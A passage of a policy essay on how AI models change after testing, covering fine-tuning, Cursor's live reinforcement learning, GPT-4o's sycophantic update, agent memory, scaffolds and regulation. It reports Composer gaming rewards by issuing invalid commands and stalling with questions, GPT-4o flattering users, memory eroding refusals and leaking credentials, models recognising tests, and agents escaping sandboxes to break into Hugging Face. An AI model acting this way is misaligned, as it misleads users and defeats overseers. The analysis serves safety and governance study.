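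Tests can also reject acceptable variants. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the same dataset and settings had once produced a variant that passed but now produced one that failed. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. One complaint can't establish how common such errors are, but it shows that a verdict can depend on when the provider ran the test.

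Once a variant is in service, the provider can monitor its use. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or cut off an individual end user after a clear violation. In November 2026 Google Cloud made a label for individual end users generally available, so that a company reselling Gemini can help Google trace a violation to one person. Monitoring can pick up problems that a general test misses, because it covers the prompts the variant receives in use. Outsiders can't easily judge how much misuse this stops, since only the provider sees the traffic.

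Finally, providers limit who can fine-tune their models. OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning in 2025 for verified organisations only, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Such limits protect a company's own models but do less to prevent misuse in general, because someone refused access to GPT-5 can fine-tune a large open model instead.

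### Who is responsible in case A?

In the insurance example, the law could hold the developer, the software company or the insurance agent liable for the discrimination. Wilf-Townsend finds none of them an easy choice. The agent caused the change but did not intend it and had little ability to foresee it. The developer understands models best but did not make the change. The software company applied a general tool in a field with its own risks and laws.

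Wilf-Townsend's concern that knowledge and control could come apart is about models that learn from their users, but fine-tuning already separates the two to some extent:

| Party | What it controls | What it is in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The original model, the training service and access to the variant | How to test models, but usually not how the tool affects people seeking insurance |
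| Software company | The training data and the product's purpose | The insurance business, but often not what else the training changed |
| Insurer | How its staff use the tool | Its actual decisions and the complaints about them |

One reply is that a provider keeps nearly all its control over a variant it hosts. It can refuse the fine-tuning data, test the result, monitor how people use it and switch it off. A fine-tuning job also has a definite end, which gives the provider an obvious time to test, unlike a model that learns continuously from its users. This reply depends on companies continuing to host individual versions centrally, which Wilf-Townsend leaves open as a question, and it fails once a customer has downloaded the weights.

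Even a provider that controls the model by hosting it needs information about applicants and outcomes to judge whether an insurer is treating people fairly. The insurer holds that information and may have good reason not to share it. Customers' privacy can also limit what anyone learns afterwards. Microsoft's service records only whether a variant was deployable, so an investigator could not tell from that record how close the insurance tool had come to failing.

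In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether anyone would be legally liable if a customer's fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards and harm followed, since the fine-tuning might break the causal link between the developer and the harm. They argued that a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the original developer did. That is probably unrealistic for a small company, which could not repeat a large developer's testing.

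Basing each party's responsibility on what it can find out would be more practical. The provider should test every hosted variant for weakened refusals and general misbehaviour, and keep the detailed results. The software company chose the data and knows what the product is for, so it should test for discrimination before selling it. The insurer should check the tool's real decisions and report any problems. The software company's test matters most in case A, because a general safety test is unlikely to reveal biased pricing and the insurer would discover it only after treating some applicants unfairly. Yet if the product is for car insurance, the AI Act probably does not require the software company to test for discrimination.

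## Are models already learning while people use them?

In case B, the provider updates the model every day from users' feedback, so the training has no end, unlike a customer's fine-tuning job. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, already trains in much this way. As far as the public record shows, nobody has released a general-purpose model whose weights change while it works on a user's request.

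The term "continual learning" covers several practices. For a regulator, they differ mainly in when the weights change and whether anyone can test the new weights before they are used.

| Practice | When the weights change | Chance to test first | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback for the next version | At each release, often months apart | Yes | Common |
| Frequent retraining on live use (case B) | Every few hours or days | Brief | Cursor has done it with coding models |
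| Weights that update during use | While the model handles a user's input | None for the new weights | Research, with no known general-purpose product |

Most providers collect feedback and then release a new version based on it. GitHub, for instance, has shipped several major updates to the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit.

Some people in the industry expected models to be learning during use by now. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that Anthropic's chief executive had said there was evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. But Google Research's *The sleep framework*, posted on 27 October 2026, still described deployed language models as "largely static". Outsiders can't fully check this, because providers publish little about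 how often they change their models' weights.

Some products come closer to learning during use. The investment firm Radical Ventures says models from Writer, a company it has invested in, periodically update their weights with recent insights. That sounds like frequent retraining, and an investor has a reason to make it sound impressive. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature for factory vision software, which performs a much narrower task than a chatbot.

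### How Cursor learns from accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

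Each action by the model earns a score, called a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises the reward will therefore show suggestions above the 25% threshold and withhold those below it. Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

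Cursor then adjusts the weights with a method called a policy gradient. In its standard form, it estimates how the average reward, *J*, changes with the weights, θ:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log p(a | s; θ)]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action and *R* is the reward. The update makes actions with high rewards more likely. E is an average over the current model's actions, but after an update, the responses Cursor has collected came from the old model, so Cursor has to give users the new one to collect more.

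Each release is therefore a step in training the next version. A rule requiring three weeks of testing before every release would cut off the fresh data the method depends on.

One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage was otherwise the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

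Whether programmers accept a suggestion is an imperfect measure of what they want. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

Other developers can copy the basic method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, though some of those users may still be thinking.

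### Composer and reward gaming

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so training on real use removes a source of error.

Cursor gathers billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of its model and turns their reactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

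Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor does not report how many updates they took. None of the three figures measures safety.

Composer is a specialised product built from a general-purpose model. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started with the open model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on code. Cursor still announces named releases, as in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. With frequent retraining, one name can cover many sets of weights, whereas each of Anthropic's model identifiers refers to a single snapshot.

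Live training also taught Composer some habits that Cursor did not want. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. It would have edited less and less, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

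Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want the work done and react badly when it isn't. Each trick then alerts developers to a problem they can fix. The argument is plausible for missing code, which a programmer will soon notice. It is weaker when users like the bad behaviour, as many apparently did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

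### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in separate rounds rather than training it continuously. In each round, it collected feedback, trained a new version, tested it and then released it. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the update that made the model sycophantic.

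The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some involving memory and newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This was OpenAI's early assessment, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

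OpenAI put the update through its usual review before release. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The release process had no test for flattery, and the safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

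The trial with users was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that had learned to win users' approval would score well on that measure.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

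OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. Laws such as SB 53 have a weakness here because they leave developers to decide which changes are substantial, and a developer can misjudge a change in good faith.

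OpenAI could at least reverse the damage by restoring an earlier version. If the same tendency had built up over 200 daily updates, the company would have had to choose which version to restore, and it would have lost anything useful the model had learned after that version.

### Why networks forget

Cursor retrains its models in separate steps and checks each result. A model that updated itself during use would have to learn safely without that check. This is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the term to McCloskey and Cohen, who found that the forgetting was much worse in networks than in people.

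A toy network with two weights shows the cause. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1, so it already has the old skill of answering 2 when the input is (1, 1). It now has to learn to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0).

Training on the new example raises w₁ to 3 but does not change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output for that example. The network now outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right output for both inputs, but the new example contains no information that would lead training to those weights.

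Training on both examples together would find those weights, so developers often mix old data with new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

### Research on models that update themselves

Test-time training limits the damage by changing the model only temporarily. To solve a visual puzzle, for instance, a system can rotate and flip the solved examples it was given, train briefly on the results, and then answer. S&P Global (2026) singles out a later method, TTT-E2E, as a possibly more viable route to continual learning with long texts.

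Test-time training poses much the same problem for evaluators as in-context adaptation if the provider discards the weight changes afterwards. The weights that produced an answer differ from the original ones, but a tester can recreate them by repeating the training procedure with the same input.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that makes lasting changes to a model using training material the model writes itself, called self-edits. Given a passage of text, the model might list several implications, and the system then fine-tunes the model on that list. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that most improve the model's later answers.

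This raised accuracy on questions about the passages, asked without the text in view, from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own material also worked better than material from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On visual puzzles, SEAL succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% when the model had not learned to write good self-edits and 0% with no change to its weights. The puzzle test was small, with 29 successes in 40 attempts, five at each of eight puzzles that the researchers had chosen as solvable.

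With SEAL, later self-edits can make the model forget what it learned from earlier ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each self-edit and rejects or scales down those that would cause too much forgetting. Such a gate protects only the skills it measures, so it would also need to test the model's refusals to preserve them.

Google researchers have tried changing the structure of the network. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) says that an ordinary language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words of the current text to each other, adapts with every word, while the blocks that store long-term knowledge never change after training.

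Their model, Hope, has blocks that update at various intervals. A block with interval *C* adds up the corrections from the last *C* tokens and then applies them all at once:

θ ← θ − Σ η ∇L(θ; x)

Here η sets the size of each correction, and *L* measures the model's error on each piece of input, *x*. If one block updated every thousand tokens and another every million, the fast one would pick up new information quickly but soon lose it. The slow one would keep its knowledge longer, so the model could partly recover what the fast block had forgotten.

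Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Language Models Need Sleep*, which adds periods when the model takes in little or no new data. During this "sleep", the model copies recent knowledge into newly activated weights in its slower blocks, then trains on examples it generated. They argue that a continual learner has no separate training and test time, only active and sleeping phases. A sleep phase would give a provider a regular time to test the model, but Hope's faster blocks would start changing again as soon as the phase ended.

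The sleep method reached 48.9% on questions about a newly learned passage, compared with 46.7% for SEAL. It solved 80% of the small set of puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and 10% for test-time training. If the researchers scored the puzzles as Zweiger and colleagues did, the lead over SEAL is three attempts out of 40.

A test with two unfamiliar languages gives better evidence of reduced forgetting. Models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English, one language after the other. A model that relied on in-context learning did much worse after learning both, while a version of Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned only one.

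Researchers disagree about how much progress this is. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The Hope models in that work had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Behrouz also doubted that the work was enough to solve the problem.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic, calling forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. DeepSeek may be working on the problem too. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* reports on a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder calls continual learning central to the company's research, though the company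 has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

### How a test result goes out of date

Case B does not require any of this research to succeed, because frequent retraining already works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways its imaginary coding assistant could come to differ from the version evaluators tested.

The assistant might learn a dangerous ability, such as exploiting software flaws, from conversations with security researchers who discuss those flaws for legitimate reasons. This is conjecture. Cursor has shown that live training can improve a model at its intended work, but there is no public report of a model gaining a dangerous ability this way.

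A model that learns from live use might also refuse less often, because users reward it for complying. Nobody has publicly documented this either, but the indirect evidence is stronger. Fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened refusals in experiments, and GPT-4o became too agreeable after OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings. Composer's broken commands and needless questions also show that live training can produce behaviour the developer never intended.

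Finally, the assistant might learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Models can already recognise some tests without learning from live use. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes wrote during evaluations that it was probably being tested. But there is no public report of live updates teaching a model to do this, so that part of the scenario is conjecture.

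Goemans and colleagues add that malicious users could feed bad data to a model that learns during use. Such an attack would probably be harder on a model with millions of users than on one adapted to a single company. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would also give evaluators more models to test.

Even without an attack, a careful evaluation takes time. Suppose evaluators save a copy of the assistant, spend three weeks testing it and publish their report on day 21. The provider has meanwhile released an update every day, so the report describes a model 21 versions behind the one in use. Faster updates make the gap larger:

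| Time between updates | Versions released during a three-week evaluation |
|---|---|
| About ten weeks (GPT-4o in its first year) | Usually none |
| One day (case B) | 21 |
| Five hours (Composer at its fastest) | About 100 |
| Two hours (Tab) | About 250 |

Testing the live service instead of a saved copy would not solve the problem, because the results would mix answers from about 21 versions and the assistant might train on the evaluators' questions. Starting a new evaluation as soon as the last one ended would help only a little, because the newest report would still be 21 versions behind on the day it came out and almost 42 behind just before the next one replaced it.

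The number of versions doesn't measure how much the model has changed. Twenty-one small updates might hardly change it, while the single GPT-4o update changed that model a lot. But small changes can matter if they all go in the same direction. If the assistant's refusal rate fell from 98% by 0.1 percentage points a day, as in the earlier example, the evaluators would report that it complied with 2% of dangerous requests. The true figure would be 4.1% by the day they published and 6.2% three weeks later.

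## Can a system change while its weights stay the same?

A model's answers depend on its weights, its input and the software around it. A provider could truthfully say that it is running the same weights evaluators tested, even if the agent its customers use refuses less often or can do more than the tested one. In case C the difference comes from notes the agent keeps, and in case D it comes partly from new tools.

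### How text changes behaviour for one session

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Before choosing each token, it processes everything in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once. That text includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents and whatever the model has written so far. If θ stands for the weights, *c* for this context and *x* for the latest request, the answer is a random draw from:

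p(· | θ, c, x)

Training changes θ, while in-context adaptation changes only *c*.

Suppose a claims handler pastes in three old insurance claims, each marked "simple" or "complex" under the office's own rules, and asks the model to label a fourth. The model has never seen those rules, but the examples make a label that fits their pattern more probable, so the model will often label the fourth claim correctly. A written instruction can have the same effect. When the handler opens a new session the next morning, *c* no longer contains the examples, so they no longer affect the model's answers.

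Context can also change how safely a model behaves. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that exposes agents to 400 safety threats after different numbers of ordinary tasks. The agents were least safe at the start of a conversation, and completing five to ten routine tasks first made them substantially safer without making them less useful. An evaluator who always opened with the dangerous request would therefore overstate the risk later in the conversation. Overstating the risk is a fairly safe mistake, but the evaluation would still cover only one state of the system.

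### How memory makes a change last

An agent's memory is a store outside the model, often just a folder of text files. During a task or after it, the model writes down something that may help later, such as which command runs a project's tests. In a later session, the scaffold puts some of the stored text back into the context, or the model looks it up with a search tool. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe the agent's answer after ℓ past interactions as a draw from:

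π(· | x, r(x, ℓ))

Here π is the model, whose weights are fixed, and r(x, ℓ) is the text the memory returns for the request *x*. That text can change after every interaction the agent has, so the same request may get one answer in January and another in June.

Afdideh and colleagues treat prompts and retrieved documents as a single mechanism, context injection, whose persistence depends on whether the text is used for one request or is kept as part of a maintained set-up. A user's typed correction disappears when the session ends. If the agent saves it in a shared store, it can affect everyone whose agent reads from that store.

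Some systems load the same notes at the start of every session. Others search their saved notes for ones that resemble the current request, which lets them keep many more notes but can bring up one from an unrelated job. Many also merge old notes into summaries, so an agent may rely on a statement that wasn't in any of the original notes.

### Memory and skills in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent saves things like build commands and users' preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes at the start of each session. The comparable feature in OpenAI's Codex is off by default and was not available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland at launch, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

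Companies can have several agents on Anthropic's platform share one memory store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can restore an earlier version of the store or remove content from its history.

In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and reorganises the memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature* reports that the process can read up to 100 sessions and builds a new memory store without changing the old one. Developers can review the changes before they take effect or let dreaming update the memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

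ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic too. At its launch in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip becomes a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of their stored memories. OpenAI designed the system for hundreds of millions of users, so one model may run with hundreds of millions of different sets of memories.

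Agents can also load skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes programs for a particular kind of task. The agent starts with only each skill's name and description, and opens the full instructions if the task seems to need them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* warns that a malicious skill could make an agent leak data, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025 and hopes that agents will eventually write and test their own skills.

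### What memory adds to an agent's abilities

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested memory on 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank. An agent attempted each task four times, with another model playing the customer. The agent without memory could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next. The agent with memory wrote a short rule after each attempt and could look it up later.

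With the open-weight model Mistral Large, memory raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also saw the correct actions after each failure. With the fuller feedback, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Each model's notes also helped the other model. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it read Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral's. A weaker model can therefore gain from a stronger one's experience without any training, and a count of training compute would not reflect the improvement.

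These gains come partly from repetition. The agent met the same 97 tasks in every round and, after a failure, could save the right steps for next time. A real bank's customers also repeat their questions, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how memory helps with new problems. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

Notes that agents write without such feedback can make them perform worse. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills curated by people raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Those agents had to write instructions for a task without first trying to solve it, which may explain part of the difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that even good skills helped less when agents had to find and choose them unaided, and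 that the benefit nearly vanished when the collection lacked curated skills. A regulator in case C therefore can't assume that months of notes have made an agent more capable.

### What memory does to safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary software repair problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it used. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. The agent's weights stayed the same throughout, but its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

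Adding one sentence that told the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%, still far below its rate without memory.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested an agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. An evaluator who tested it at round 50 would have seen no warning. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, so it can't show how common such collapses are.

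In a further experiment, seven leading models chose an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average when they had memory, and never without it. The researchers had written the remembered histories by hand to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the figure is a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary use.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested ordinary, harmless histories instead. They built up the memories of office assistants from thousands of routine messages, saved copies at regular intervals and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the assistant behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In one example, the memory had merged two employees' severance payments, of £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

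Violations generally became more common as memory grew. On simulated medical and university records, designs that searched widely through old material reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. This stress test used requests that had already caused problems in a pilot, so everyday rates would be lower. The upward trend also appeared with randomly chosen requests. Shuffling the history did not remove the trend, which suggests that the memory's content matters more than its order.

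Agents running on 2026 models showed the same trend. Al-Tawaha and colleagues filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated work, then gave them 20 programming jobs that could expose passwords or other credentials. Leaks increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 reached a leak rate of 10% on one platform and 30% on another, the equivalent of two jobs and six, so the platform seemed to affect leaks even when the weights were the same.

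A few ordinary tasks made agents safer in the cold-start experiment, but a long history made them less safe here. The results are compatible because the cold-start experiment used openly harmful requests, while this one mostly measured whether private information ended up in the wrong place. An evaluator who tests case C's agent only with an empty memory could therefore overestimate the risk from openly harmful requests and underestimate the risk of privacy leaks.

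### Gains from tools and scaffolds

By itself, a language model only produces text. A scaffold is software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next command based on that result. A code browser lets the model look through a program too large for its context window, and a debugger lets it check whether a suspected flaw makes the program crash.

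Changing the scaffold can affect safety as well as ability. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding system built on Qwen2.5-72B, scoring it only on how well it programmed. The method replaced a single answer with three attempts and a step that chose the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new arrangement looked harmless, but the selection step sometimes chose a more detailed solution that was also more dangerous.

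Goemans and colleagues call improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training "non-model gains", and divide the present ones into three kinds:

| Kind | What someone adds | Evidence they give |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation per answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens |
| Systems gain | Tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds or narrow fine-tuning | Big Sleep's discovery of an unknown software flaw |
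| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or hardware | Growing partnerships between developers and national-security bodies |

They expect further gains from putting models in robots, from continual learning and from the combined effects of wide use. Their categories don't strictly follow whether the weights change, since fine-tuning for a narrow purpose counts as a systems gain. In every category, the developer may be unable to find the gains before release.

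A developer tests a model with the best scaffold it can build in the time available, but thousands of outsiders may later build a better one. Building a scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and once people know the design they can copy it freely. Goemans and colleagues point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for cyber espionage in autumn 2025. They also accept that most products built on frontier models do not extend what AI can do.

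To indicate how large an asset gain could be, Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Davidson and colleagues expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect, and specialised data sometimes matched a thousandfold increase. The estimate predates today's reasoning models and doesn't cover classified material, so it mainly shows that large gains were already possible then. Goemans and colleagues say that the effect of restricted assets is hard to assess, and they call for better measurement of all three kinds.

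One objection is that the underlying model still limits what tools can achieve. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities, even if only frontier models have the most advanced ones. This is a good argument for looking beyond the newest models, but testing those models remains as important as before. Another objection is that alternatives to current rules are premature. The group answers that waiting for those rules to fail would leave governments unprepared. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if some responsibility moved to companies that build on its models, though the group would keep developers' existing duties.

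### Is memory easier to regulate than weights?

Memory looks like the easier problem because people can read it. An investigator who wants to know why an agent started giving refunds can search its notes, find the entry and delete it.

| | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Not in any useful way | Usually, because it is text |
| Can someone remove one lesson? | No reliable method exists | Yes, but copies and summaries may survive |
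| How many versions are there? | One for each release or variant | Possibly one for each user or team |
| Who holds it? | Usually the provider, unless the weights are public | The provider, a customer or the user |
| What determines its effect? | The input and the scaffold | Those, and the model that reads it |

Reading the notes helps less when each one is harmless on its own. The notes about the two severance payments were accurate, and an auditor would have had no reason to delete either. The number of possible combinations also makes advance testing difficult. If just 20 notes can each be present or absent, an agent's memory can be in more than a million states (2^20).

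The effect of notes also varies by model. In the credential tests, leaks increased most with memory growth for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer who switches to a new model but keeps the agent's old notes is therefore using a combination of model and notes that neither the old tests nor the new model's system card covers.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built an automatic monitor that examines the retrieved text before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of violations in two simulated offices, but its other scores imply that around half of its warnings were false alarms, which could make it tiresome in daily use. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that auditing or removing memory reduced the transfer of harmful goals to later sessions but did not end it.

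A provider can't enforce good behaviour by writing a rule into memory. Anthropic says Claude Code treats its notes as context, and tells users who need to block an action to do so in the surrounding software.

Once someone has found a problem, memory is easier to repair than weights, especially if the system keeps a log and old versions. But memory is often harder to test in advance, because no single memory represents all users, and officials would have to read private material to examine real users' memories. A rule for case C should therefore require logs and the ability to restore an earlier state, which some products already offer. It should not rely on anyone reviewing every note.

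### Cases C and D under the law

Notes and tools add nothing to the training compute that counts toward regulatory thresholds, and Ansari finds that the EU's threshold does not address inference. The EU's one-third rule, which determines when a customer who modifies a model becomes a model provider, also counts only training compute. A customer could therefore transform an agent's behaviour through memory without becoming a provider.

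| Rule | Case C: months of notes | Case D: new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds and the EU one-third rule | No effect | No effect |
| Transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois | New report only if the developer treats the result as a substantially modified model | Same; an outsider who adds tools owes no report |
| EU duties on models with systemic risk | The model's provider must keep assessing risk, but may not see customers' notes | The model's provider must keep assessing risk, but may not know of outsiders' tools |
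| EU high-risk rules | Cover the whole system, if its use is on the list | Same |
| China's rules on public services | Cover the service; new assessment after an important update | Same |
| Duties to report serious incidents | Apply to covered developers after harm or a dangerous event | Same |

The EU's high-risk rules fit case C best. They require safeguards against feedback loops in systems that keep learning, and an agent that keeps notes later reads its own outputs as inputs. The requirement concerns systems, so it arguably applies even though the agent's weights stay fixed.

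Under the state laws, the duties depend largely on who adds the tools. A frontier developer that gives its own model a debugger has to decide whether the result is a substantially modified version. A security company that does the same with someone else's model hasn't trained anything, so it isn't a frontier developer. In Europe, the security company would normally be the provider of a system, with few duties under the AI Act unless the use is high-risk.

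General laws still apply to such a company. Goemans and colleagues list product liability, negligence, data protection, consumer protection and industry-specific rules. Data protection law directly affects an agent's memory, since people can ask a company to correct or erase what it holds about them. But a company could honour every such request and still run an agent that has learned to give unsafe advice, because the note that led to the advice might not mention anyone.

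## What do the rules miss before a model is released?

In case E, a developer trains a model and uses it only in-house. Rules whose main duties begin at release place few requirements on that developer, on the assumption that a model can do little harm before then. That assumption is less reasonable now that developers train and test agents than it was when researchers mostly typed test questions into an unreleased model and read the answers.

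During reinforcement learning, an agent runs commands, edits files and installs software, usually in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what its commands can reach. A developer may run thousands of these agents at once on its own network. Its staff also give agents real work, such as writing the company's software. If the isolation fails, an agent can reach other people's computers before the developer has decided whether to sell the model.

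### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

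Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

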